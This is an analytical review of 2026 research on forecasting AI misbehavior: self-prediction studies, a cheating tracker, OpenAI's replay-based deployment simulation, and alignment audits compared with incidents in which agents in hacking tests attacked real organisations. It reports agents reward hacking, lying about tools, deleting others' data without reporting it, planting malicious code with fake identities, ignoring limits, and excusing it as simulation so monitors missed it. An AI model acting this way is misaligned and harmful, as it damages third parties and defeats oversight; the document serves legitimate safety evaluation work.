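*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether models can report on their own conduct. The researchers measured how often nine models misbehaved in different situations, then asked each model to predict its own rates. They ran three of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The nine evaluations covered behavior such as sycophancy, lying under pressure and breaking company policy, and some involved tools. One test measured how often a model gave up a correct answer in each exam subject when the user objected. Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0% for every subject.

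| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the items but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, shown the items and asked about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

Models therefore predicted their own behavior no more accurately than that of AI agents in general, and they predicted better behavior from themselves. Where a high rate meant harm, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. This supports the doubts that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young raised about self-knowledge. However, the correlations are across situations within one model, so they don't show whether models that describe themselves as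 safer than other models really are.

Other models' behavior was the best predictor, which suggests a developer could learn more from testing a similar model than from questioning the new one. But this method worked worst for agents. Its correlation was 0.89 for a set of questions about reward hacking, 0.30 for simulated scenarios in which an agent could harm its employer, and −0.09 for one set of customer-service tasks.

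Value statements can also fail to predict how models will differ, because every model gives the same answer. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models declared a strong or absolute commitment to their rules in every run. Under pressure, Gemma broke them in 2.9% of runs, DeepSeek in 5.5% and GLM in 6.2%. The declarations were accurate more than 90% of the time, but nobody could have predicted from them that GLM would break the rules about twice as often as Gemma. The researchers did not test more specific questions, which might have separated the models better.

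### Why answers and actions may still agree

Some evidence suggests that what models say and do comes from a common disposition. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) describes models that became broadly harmful after further training. In one test, researchers told a model that harmless agents always answer in French and harmful ones in German, then recorded which language it used. The models' self-assessments changed after researchers realigned the models. A questionnaire might therefore detect a large change in a model's character, even if it cannot predict how often the model will behave a certain way in particular situations.

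Training a model's text responses can also affect how it uses tools. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports a small pilot that trained models to refuse harmful requests in plain text. In three combinations of model and training method, the refusals carried over to tool calls, and the models still made at least 94.9% of their harmless calls. After the same training, other models made repeated, meaningless tool calls or stopped using tools even for harmless requests.

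Misbehavior can also spread from one task to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) showed agents a teammate's cheat that had passed review, then gave them a new problem with no teammates' work to copy. Of these agents, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen a cheat. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions research from August 2026 in which Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

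Blandfort and Pawar also list five earlier studies in which stated preferences or values did predict behavior in particular settings. They point out that those studies did not compare against other models' behavior, so some of the agreement could reflect what AI assistants have in common.

But training can also make a model's answers a worse guide to its actions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who applied standard safety training to a misaligned model. Afterwards the model behaved well in chat tests, because the training resembled them, but not in agent tasks. A developer who sees a refusal score rise after training on refusals therefore cannot assume that the model's behavior when using tools has improved as much.

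### Tests that let the model act

Testing an agent on tasks shows its actions directly, without inferring them from its answers. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant run five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished the task without reporting the deletion.

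The table shows seven of the 20 models, with figures from Gray Swan, Faisal and InternetUA.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

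The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, so the test separates models far more clearly than the declarations of commitment did. Google's three models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so knowing the developer is a poor substitute for testing each model. Each figure is an average over the scenarios and can hide a high rate in one of them. An agent that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would also score 0.8%.

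These tests are still offline because the agents act in scenarios that Gray Swan wrote, so the scores do not measure how often agents cheat in customers' work. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that models do not memorize them in training, but this does not make the scenarios more like real jobs. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view that such cheating is a warning about settings with higher stakes. That is plausible given the evidence that cheating spreads between tasks, but the tracker's cheating rate does not measure cheating in those settings.

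Tests in which a model acts can also predict its behavior poorly. Blandfort and Pawar also tested models on newly generated scenarios of the same kind as the original evaluations. Behavior in the new scenarios had an average correlation of only 0.14 with behavior in the originals, while showing the models the original items and asking them gave 0.24. The new scenarios were much more predictive for the simulations in which an agent could harm its employer, with a correlation of 0.56.

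An agent's behavior can depend as much on its surroundings as on the task. Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see its neighbors' work. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A developer who tested agents only among honest neighbors could measure the 2% rate accurately but underestimate cheating by a factor of 22 in a team where it had begun.

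## Can replayed conversations forecast how often a new model will misbehave?

A developer with millions of users can take test scenarios from recent conversations instead of inventing them. OpenAI does this with a method it calls deployment simulation. It replays past ChatGPT conversations up to a user's message, has an unreleased model write the next reply, and counts the bad replies. Williams and colleagues published the method in June 2026 and compared its forecasts with what the models did after release. The forecasts were good at showing which behaviors would become much more or less common. On average, though, they were no more accurate than assuming that a new model misbehaves exactly as often as the last one, and one forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

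### The five steps

Call the unreleased model X and the model now in use Y.

1. The developer draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with Y. It keeps each conversation up to and including that message (the prefix) and discards the rest.
2. X writes the next reply to each prefix, running in software that resembles the live product as closely as possible.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
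4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, fixes a grading instruction for each kind, and has a grader model count them. The share of replies that show misbehavior c is r_c(X → Y). This is the forecast of r_c(X), the rate once X is live.
5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with X and compares the two rates.

The model before the arrow writes the reply, and the prefix comes from conversations with the model after the arrow. Suppose Birch is answering the shop's customers, and the shop replays 10,000 of those conversations with Ash writing the next reply. If Ash reveals an address in 3 of them, r_leak(Ash → Birch) is 30 per 100,000.

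Because X writes its own replies, evaluators don't need to estimate its behavior by reweighting a log of Y's replies. For ordinary chat, however, the test is still open-loop because the conversation ends after one reply.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with four models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They used prefixes from each model's conversations to forecast how the next model would behave, which gave forecasts for three releases. The graders looked for 20 categories of behavior. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine included inventing facts, lying about what a tool returned, and claiming to have finished work that wasn't done. Unlike most of the recommender and robot studies, this one measured misbehavior itself.

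### Large changes and small ones

OpenAI already had another test for nine of the disallowed-content categories. It consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, so it is adversarial by design. The two methods could be compared on 27 changes in live rates across three releases.

| Size of the change in the live rate | Changes | Simulation right about direction | Adversarial prompts right about direction |
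|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5x | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Less than 1.5x | 14 | 8 | 9 |

The simulation was nearly always right about large changes, but neither method did much better than chance on small ones. Errors on small changes matter less because they do a developer little harm.

Three of the adversarial prompts' six errors on large changes concerned extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so they could not detect a change. Without extremism, the simulation scores 9 of 10 and the prompts score 7 of 10, a much less decisive gap. The live extremism rates are also uncertain. GPT-5.1's rate of 2.0 per 100,000 corresponds to about four replies in a sample of 200,000.

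Across all 20 categories, including those with no adversarial prompts, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of large changes. OpenAI's research summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that the predicted rates were off by a median factor of 1.5.

### A high correlation and a failed test

Over the 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases), predicted and live rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which treats a tenfold gap between rare behaviors the same as one between common behaviors. The correlation is high, but the data did not support Williams and colleagues' preregistered prediction that the simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's rates more accurately than GPT-5.2's live rates did (p ≈ 0.66).

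These results are compatible because a forecast can achieve a high correlation across categories mostly by identifying which behaviors are common. Copying last July's temperatures in twenty cities to forecast this July's would produce a high correlation, since Cairo is always hotter than Oslo, but it would give no information about whether this July will be warmer than last July. Similarly, GPT-5.4 invented facts about 150 times as often as it showed signs of thinking it was being tested, and any forecast that puts the first rate far above the second achieves most of the correlation.

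The paper's published rates for GPT-5.4 support this. On a log scale, the simulated rates have a correlation of 0.88 with the live rates, and GPT-5.2's old rates have a correlation of 0.87. The median multiplicative error is about 1.5x for both. The table shows eight of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
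| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The simulation's forecast was best for lying about tools. The live rate tripled, and the forecast was within 5% of it. A developer relying on GPT-5.2's record would have had no warning of the increase. The forecast was worst for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had run a search. That rate also tripled, but the forecast was far below even the old rate.

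Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation beat the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories where the live rate changed by at least 1.5x, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. This split favors the simulation in the first group and the old rates in the second, because the old rates are by definition off by at least 1.5x in the first group and by less than that in the second. Developers also can't use the split before release, because they don't yet know which categories will change.

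The formal test depended heavily on a few categories. It scored a forecast p against K cases in N live replies with the negative log-likelihood:

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower score means the forecast made the observed count less surprising. For the same multiplicative error, common behaviors change this score much more than rare ones. Relative to copying the old rates, inventing facts raised the simulation's score by 0.00100 and calculator hacking raised it by 0.00057, while lying about tools lowered it by 0.00097. The other 17 categories together raised it by 0.00005. The test therefore doesn't suggest that the simulation is better on average than copying the old rates, but it is also only weak evidence that the two are equally good.

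### What the registration covered

Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the live results. They then found two errors in the registered comparison figures. One made the adversarial prompts look less accurate than they were. The other gave GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the old model's rates look less accurate as forecasts.

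| Forecasts | Better than the old rates? | Better than adversarial prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| April 20, after release but before seeing results | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing results | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

The final figure of 0.047 is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the researchers say it should not count as confirmation because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes. The only forecasts OpenAI made before the release passed neither test.

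The adversarial prompts were also a fragile basis for forecasting rates. The researchers had to convert failure rates on hard prompts into live rates, and for each category they did this by fitting a line with two free parameters to just three earlier models. For help with non-violent crime, the live rate was 11.4 per 100,000, while this method forecast 0.7 and the simulation forecast 12.0.

### Finding a misbehavior that nobody had listed

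Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran their automated audit on a simulation of that release and found the behavior, so running the audit before release would have revealed it. Existing benchmarks would have been very unlikely to detect it, because people write test questions only for behaviors they have thought of.

The audit of GPT-5.4's live conversations found no new kind of misbehavior, as the researchers had hypothesized beforehand. The conclusion assumes that the audit detects every new kind that appears at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. The only evidence that the audit is this sensitive is that it once detected a fairly common behavior the researchers already knew about.

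### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people bring different conversations to the new model, or because the replay software differs from the live product. Replaying a model on its own conversations separates these causes. For GPT-5.4,

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first ratio on the right compares two replays by the same model in the same software, so only the conversations differ. The second compares a replay with live use, and both draw on GPT-5.4's own conversations. It therefore measures environment fidelity, which is how closely the test's tools, data and responses match those in deployment.

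Suppose a new model's live rate for some behavior is 20 per 100,000. Replaying the model on its own conversations gives a rate of 10, and replaying it on the old model's conversations gives 16, which is the forecast. The replay environment halves the rate and the older conversations raise it by a factor of 1.6, so the forecast is 0.8 times the live rate. An overall error of only 1.25x can therefore result from two larger errors that partly cancel.

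Williams and colleagues found that the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5x. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by 21x, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 there.

The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate the replies and the live product's software, which they say they have since fixed. This difference would clearly affect calculator hacking, which depends on how the model calls its browser. The conversations themselves probably changed little, since people will ask GPT-5.4 to check a sum much as they asked GPT-5.2 a few months earlier. A single simulator flaw caused a similar problem in the robot study by Kadian and colleagues.

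Changes in the conversations still matter. In the typical category, the live rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI also updated the models' standing instructions during those weeks. The researchers sampled prefixes from a long period and now think that sampling from the most recent weeks would have worked better.

OpenAI has used the method for later releases, with mixed success in checking its accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, warned of "sometimes significant biases" in the estimates. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that replaying GPT-5.5 on its own conversations gave rates that differed from the live ones by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. But OpenAI could not fairly compare its earlier GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened,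 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of that family, OpenAI replayed the same kind of conversations with both GPT-5.5 and the new model. It compared the two simulated rates with each other, not with live rates, and reported the relative change, such as a 40% increase in disallowed sexual content. This comparison still holds if the simulated environment halves both models' rates, but it is wrong if the environment suppresses a behavior in only one of them, and replaying the old model would not reveal this.

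### Simulated tools for coding agents

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or edit files, and those files have changed by the time of the replay. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would solve that problem, but the model could then cause the harm the test is meant to forecast.

Williams and colleagues had another language model make up the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent, and supplied the simulator with four aids:

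- The record of the original task, so that an identical tool call can return an identical result, including any failures.
- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can run commands.
- A searchable collection of tool calls and responses from other tasks.
- Read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. With a perfect simulator, the judge would be wrong half the time. It was wrong 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% with all four. The judge and the simulator both ran on GPT-5.4, and the researchers had refined the prompts for each over eight rounds, so the continuations may still have differed in ways this judge could not detect. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI later used as the judge, was wrong 42% to 43% of the time.

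Realistic tool responses are useful only if they lead to realistic behavior. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks, its rates of misaligned behavior were close to those in real use. The GPT-5.6 card reports that the simulation also predicted that a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would more often do things that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI then saw increases "of similar magnitude" when its employees used the model. This is encouraging, but some of the prefixes came from work with a near-final version of Sol, so the situations were closer to its real use than they would be in a true forecast.

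OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test on 54,218 replayed coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehavior and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, a difference too large to be due to chance. However, Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, so it did not improve in every respect.

### Whether the model can tell

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. Replayed conversations should contain fewer clues that they are tests, since real people wrote them. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. For conventional evaluations, including coding benchmarks and tests for scheming, the figure ranged from 98.9% to 100%. The clues were mostly features of the format,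 such as an exam-style question.

Recognizing a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. In conventional alignment tests, GPT-5.2's written reasoning discussed how it would be graded or monitored in 62% to 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% in real use. The rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use. The same was true of how often the model explicitly reasoned that someone was testing its alignment.

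The advantage was smaller for the newer coding agents. In OpenAI's replayed tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested 9.6% of the time and Sol's 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work. Other models had done much of that original work, so the gap may partly reflect Astra's greater tendency to show such awareness. Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol on tasks where neither model showed awareness of being tested.

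### Public conversations instead of private ones

Outside researchers cannot replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but WildChat, a public collection, may be a substitute. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, which people agreed to share in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. When two models were compared, the WildChat forecasts were right about which would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but weak evidence for choosing a model.

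In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. The correlation between WildChat and live rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking in the replays at close to its live rate, even though the WildChat conversations were with models that predate the behavior. A new model can therefore show a misbehavior that the prefixes don't contain.

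WildChat forecasts were much worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools and claiming that unfinished work was done. They report multiplicative errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. The exact figure deserves little weight because it is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6x across all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. Errors in the six were also significantly larger in a separate statistical test. WildChat did worse on them because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

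Researchers outside the labs usually cannot see a model's private reasoning either. When the grader could not see this reasoning, the average forecast error for misalignment categories rose only from 3.6x to 4.0x, though forecasts of concealed uncertainty became about three times worse.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. Each model answered 10,000 prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each answer contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations to provoke serious misbehavior such as deception or resisting oversight. The WildChat and Petri rankings of these 11 models had a correlation of 0.973 and put 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models in the same order.

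This striking agreement is between two offline measures. Neither ranking was compared with how often the eleven models misbehaved in real use, so the result cannot show that either predicts behavior in deployment. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary conversations may reveal a general disposition that also governs high-stakes behavior. Petri's overall score may instead largely reflect ordinary faults, such as making things up, in which case the two methods agree because they measure the same thing. Release dates could also explain part of the agreement, since newer models tended to do better on both.

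### What a replay leaves out

The method tests one reply at a time. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve its estimates for ChatGPT. That is plausible for short chats, where most of the context already comes from the real conversation. The finding is less reassuring for an agent that works alone for hours, because each replay starts from a point that an earlier model reached and so misses some of the new model's compounding errors.

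Replaying conversations usually misses rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure anything that happens in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million conversations, so OpenAI still relies on adversarial tests for such cases.

Old conversations also reflect what people thought the old model could do. Few users ask a model to work unsupervised for a week if it can't do so for an afternoon, so a replay gives the new model few chances to misbehave during such work. For a similar reason, a replay of Birch's conversations would not capture the spread of the refund trick that works on Ash.

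The evidence on live rates comes from one company, which built the models, ran the replays and graded the results. The same grader scored both the forecasts and the live conversations, so a mistake it made on both would not show up as a forecasting error. The ChatGPT data exclude business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who have opted out of sharing data for model improvement. The three releases belong to a single series and came within a few months of each other. That is close to the easiest case for this method, which assumes the next model's users will resemble the last one's.

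## Did pre-release alignment audits foresee the agent incidents of 2026?

Replayed conversations rarely contain serious failures, so developers also try to provoke failures in invented scenarios, a method called alignment auditing. In 2026, AI agents undergoing cybersecurity tests attacked real people and companies, which provided an unplanned check on the audits. Earlier audits had found milder forms of the same misconduct but had not shown how serious it could become.

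### How an audit works

An alignment audit uses AI models to test another model. A scenario description specifies who the tested model works for, what tools it has and what might tempt it to misbehave. An auditor model then writes the user's messages and makes up the tool results, sometimes for hundreds of turns, and a grader model scores the transcript. Anthropic reports audit results in each model's system card and has released a public version of its auditing software, called Petri.

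An auditor model could test the shop's agent by playing the man who has lost his sister's address and inventing the order database. Such a test is closed-loop but still offline. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, considers alignment evaluations much harder than capability tests because they must determine whether a model will misbehave when it has the opportunity. The result therefore depends on which opportunities the scenarios offer.

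### Tests that reached the real internet

Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July 2026 and a fourth in September. In each, a Claude model was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise, which involves breaking into a mock network to find hidden information. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but it could reach the internet because of an error in the test environment, which an outside company had built.

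| Model | What it did | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious code in a public software library, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's, and downloaded and deleted user data | 4 |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organization's system, then stopped after recognizing a real company | 1 |
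| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside organization's machine after trying and failing to abort an impossible task | 1 |

Two of the affected organizations had not noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic found the fourth incident only in August, because its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed some runs with internet access.

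UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a separate incident in July. In 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of resulting harm. Some runs had faulty instructions that made the exercise look unsolvable within the rules, but agents also took unsanctioned actions in runs with correct instructions.

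All of this happened in tests, not in customer use. In both sets of tests, the evaluators had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking, and the institute had also deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic later found that the safeguards on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The scaffolding S and context C in the formula B = f(M, S, C) were very different from a customer's, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often customers' agents misbehave. But they show what the models did when their actions had real consequences, which no audit can show.

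Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from training and testing, and found no other case as severe. That number can't be used to calculate a rate of misbehavior, because in many of those runs the model had no route to a real system.

### What earlier audits had shown

Anthropic attributes the incidents to biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on) and recklessness (pursuing a task even when that could cause harm). Anthropic had described milder forms of both in earlier system cards. In a simulated business, for example, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to fix prices after calling the practice unethical. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had recklessly searched for users' login details.

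The audits had therefore identified the right kind of failure but not its scale. Anthropic writes that its auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present." The audits had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the network was real.

More realistic scenarios alone would not have been enough to foresee the incidents. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. The models could not reliably tell the test transcripts from records of real use. The study found no confirmed sabotage, but that result does not show how an agent would behave when stuck on an impossible hacking task. The paper lists the limited range of scenarios among the study's weaknesses.

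### Two versions of Mythos 5

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 before choosing one to release. The first version's training included tasks with a real obstacle, where the model could earn a reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic had weak evidence that these tasks made the model lazy, so it left them out of the second version's training. It also penalized the second version for asking needless questions.

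Version two did slightly worse on the alignment evaluations, but the gap was within past variation between runs. It still scored about as well as Mythos Preview, and employees found it much easier to work with, so Anthropic chose it. Anthropic now considers leaving out the practice tasks a mistake that probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusually bad behavior.

The problem was the metric's resolution, the smallest difference it can distinguish from chance. Suppose an audit runs 1,000 scenarios once on each of two versions, and each version misbehaves in about 5% of them. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 1.9 percentage points. Now suppose 10 of the scenarios are hacking exercises with no permitted solution, and one version misbehaves in 2 of them and the other in 8. This raises the second version's overall rate by only 0.6 points, so the audit would probably miss the difference.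 An audit with no such exercises could not detect the difference, even if it were run more times.

"Run-to-run" variation can also have two causes. Scores may vary when evaluators repeat an audit on the same model, and more runs will reduce that noise. Scores may also vary because training the same way twice produces different models. That variation is a poor basis for choosing between two finished versions, because one may behave worse even if the gap between their scores is no larger than retraining usually produces.

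A later experiment suggests that a more specific test could have detected the effect of this kind of training. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it further on a wider range of alignment tasks. On 12 scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, this model averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), while the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1. However, Anthropic wrote the test after the incidents, and the retrained model was not version one, so the result does not show how version one would have scored.

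### Replays with edited evidence

Anthropic and the British institute both investigated what would have made the models stop. Without touching any real system, they restarted recorded runs shortly before a harmful step, changed the information the model saw and let it continue.

Signs that the network was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote more than what it did. When it was about to commit to publishing the malicious code, it wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of replays without such signs and about 88% with them. It went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. Only a line stating that the system was on the public internet ended the original plan every time, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan in 22% of replays.

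Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the latest message reminded it to stay within the permitted systems, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

Further proof that the target was a real company made little difference to Opus 4.7, which already recognized this but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It continued to access the company's system in 67% of replays with the added proof, compared with 69% of unedited replays. A notice on the system prohibiting access reduced this to 23%, and that access was mostly limited to reading data. A direct message from the operator reduced it to zero.

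These results suggest how an audit could have missed the problem. If the auditor states the limits clearly and ends the test a few turns later, Mythos 5 will usually look obedient. The real runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, long enough for the model's earlier actions to outweigh an instruction. Anthropic is now adding audits that run for thousands of turns.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the institute's follow-up, found that Mythos 5 was even harder to stop. The researchers edited the summary that an agent uses to keep track of a long task, inserting up to 16 pieces of information that indicated the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and outside the rules, but it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16. When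 the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 replays.

The two sets of replays are not directly comparable because one put the warning in the newest message or tool result and the other put it in a summary of past work. The difference in results may be another sign that Mythos 5 gives more weight to the latest thing it reads. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), a news report on both organizations' October analyses, adds that recognizing harm early made attacks less likely, but attacks almost never stopped once begun.

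A questionnaire would have missed this behavior, because six of the seven models in Järviniemi and colleagues' main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5).

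### When a model says that nothing is real

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgment in September. When separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown each tool result from the incident on its own, they judged 79% to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly interpreted evidence that way in only about 1% of its steps. It could recognize the signs, but misread or ignored them while working on the task.

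This complicates audits, because a model that says it is in a simulation during an audit is correct. An evaluator could dismiss its misconduct as harmless role-play, but the incidents show that a model may give the same excuse when its surroundings are real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misconduct in a simulation as important evidence of misalignment, even if the model says its surroundings are simulated.

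The excuse can also mislead an AI grader. Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, and the system flagged about 1% of the actions with access to the model's reasoning and about 50% without it. An audit grader that reads the same kind of reasoning could make the same mistake, although this system was not an alignment audit.

### Reproducing the incidents

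Both organizations then built audits based on what had happened. Anthropic wrote hacking exercises that were set on a simulated internet and had no permitted solution. It counted the runs in which a model committed at least one severely harmful act, such as faking an identity, planting malicious code or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs. The institute used 100 scenarios that began after several failed attempts at the exercise, and measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

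| Model | Anthropic: any severely harmful act | UK AISI: tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |

The two tests rank the models in nearly the same order, but their rates for Mythos 5.1 differ by a factor of about 100. Some of the gap exists because a fake identity is enough to count under Anthropic's measure but not under the institute's. Anthropic also warns that its auditor tries to provoke misconduct, so its rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce.

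The institute's original runs, which took place on the real internet, can be roughly compared with its simulations. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 original runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 (3%). In the simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Mythos 5 misbehaved more often in both settings, but the simulated rates were more than twice as high, even though they counted only the last stage of an attack.

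These tests reproduce the incidents but do not show that anyone could have predicted them. The evaluators knew which conditions had preceded the misconduct and wrote them into the scenarios. If a scenario had failed to provoke the misconduct, they could have revised it until it did. The replications do show that Mythos 5's conduct was not a one-off, and developers can use them to compare later models. To show foresight, evaluators would have to run a test before anyone knew the outcome and compare its result with what happened next.

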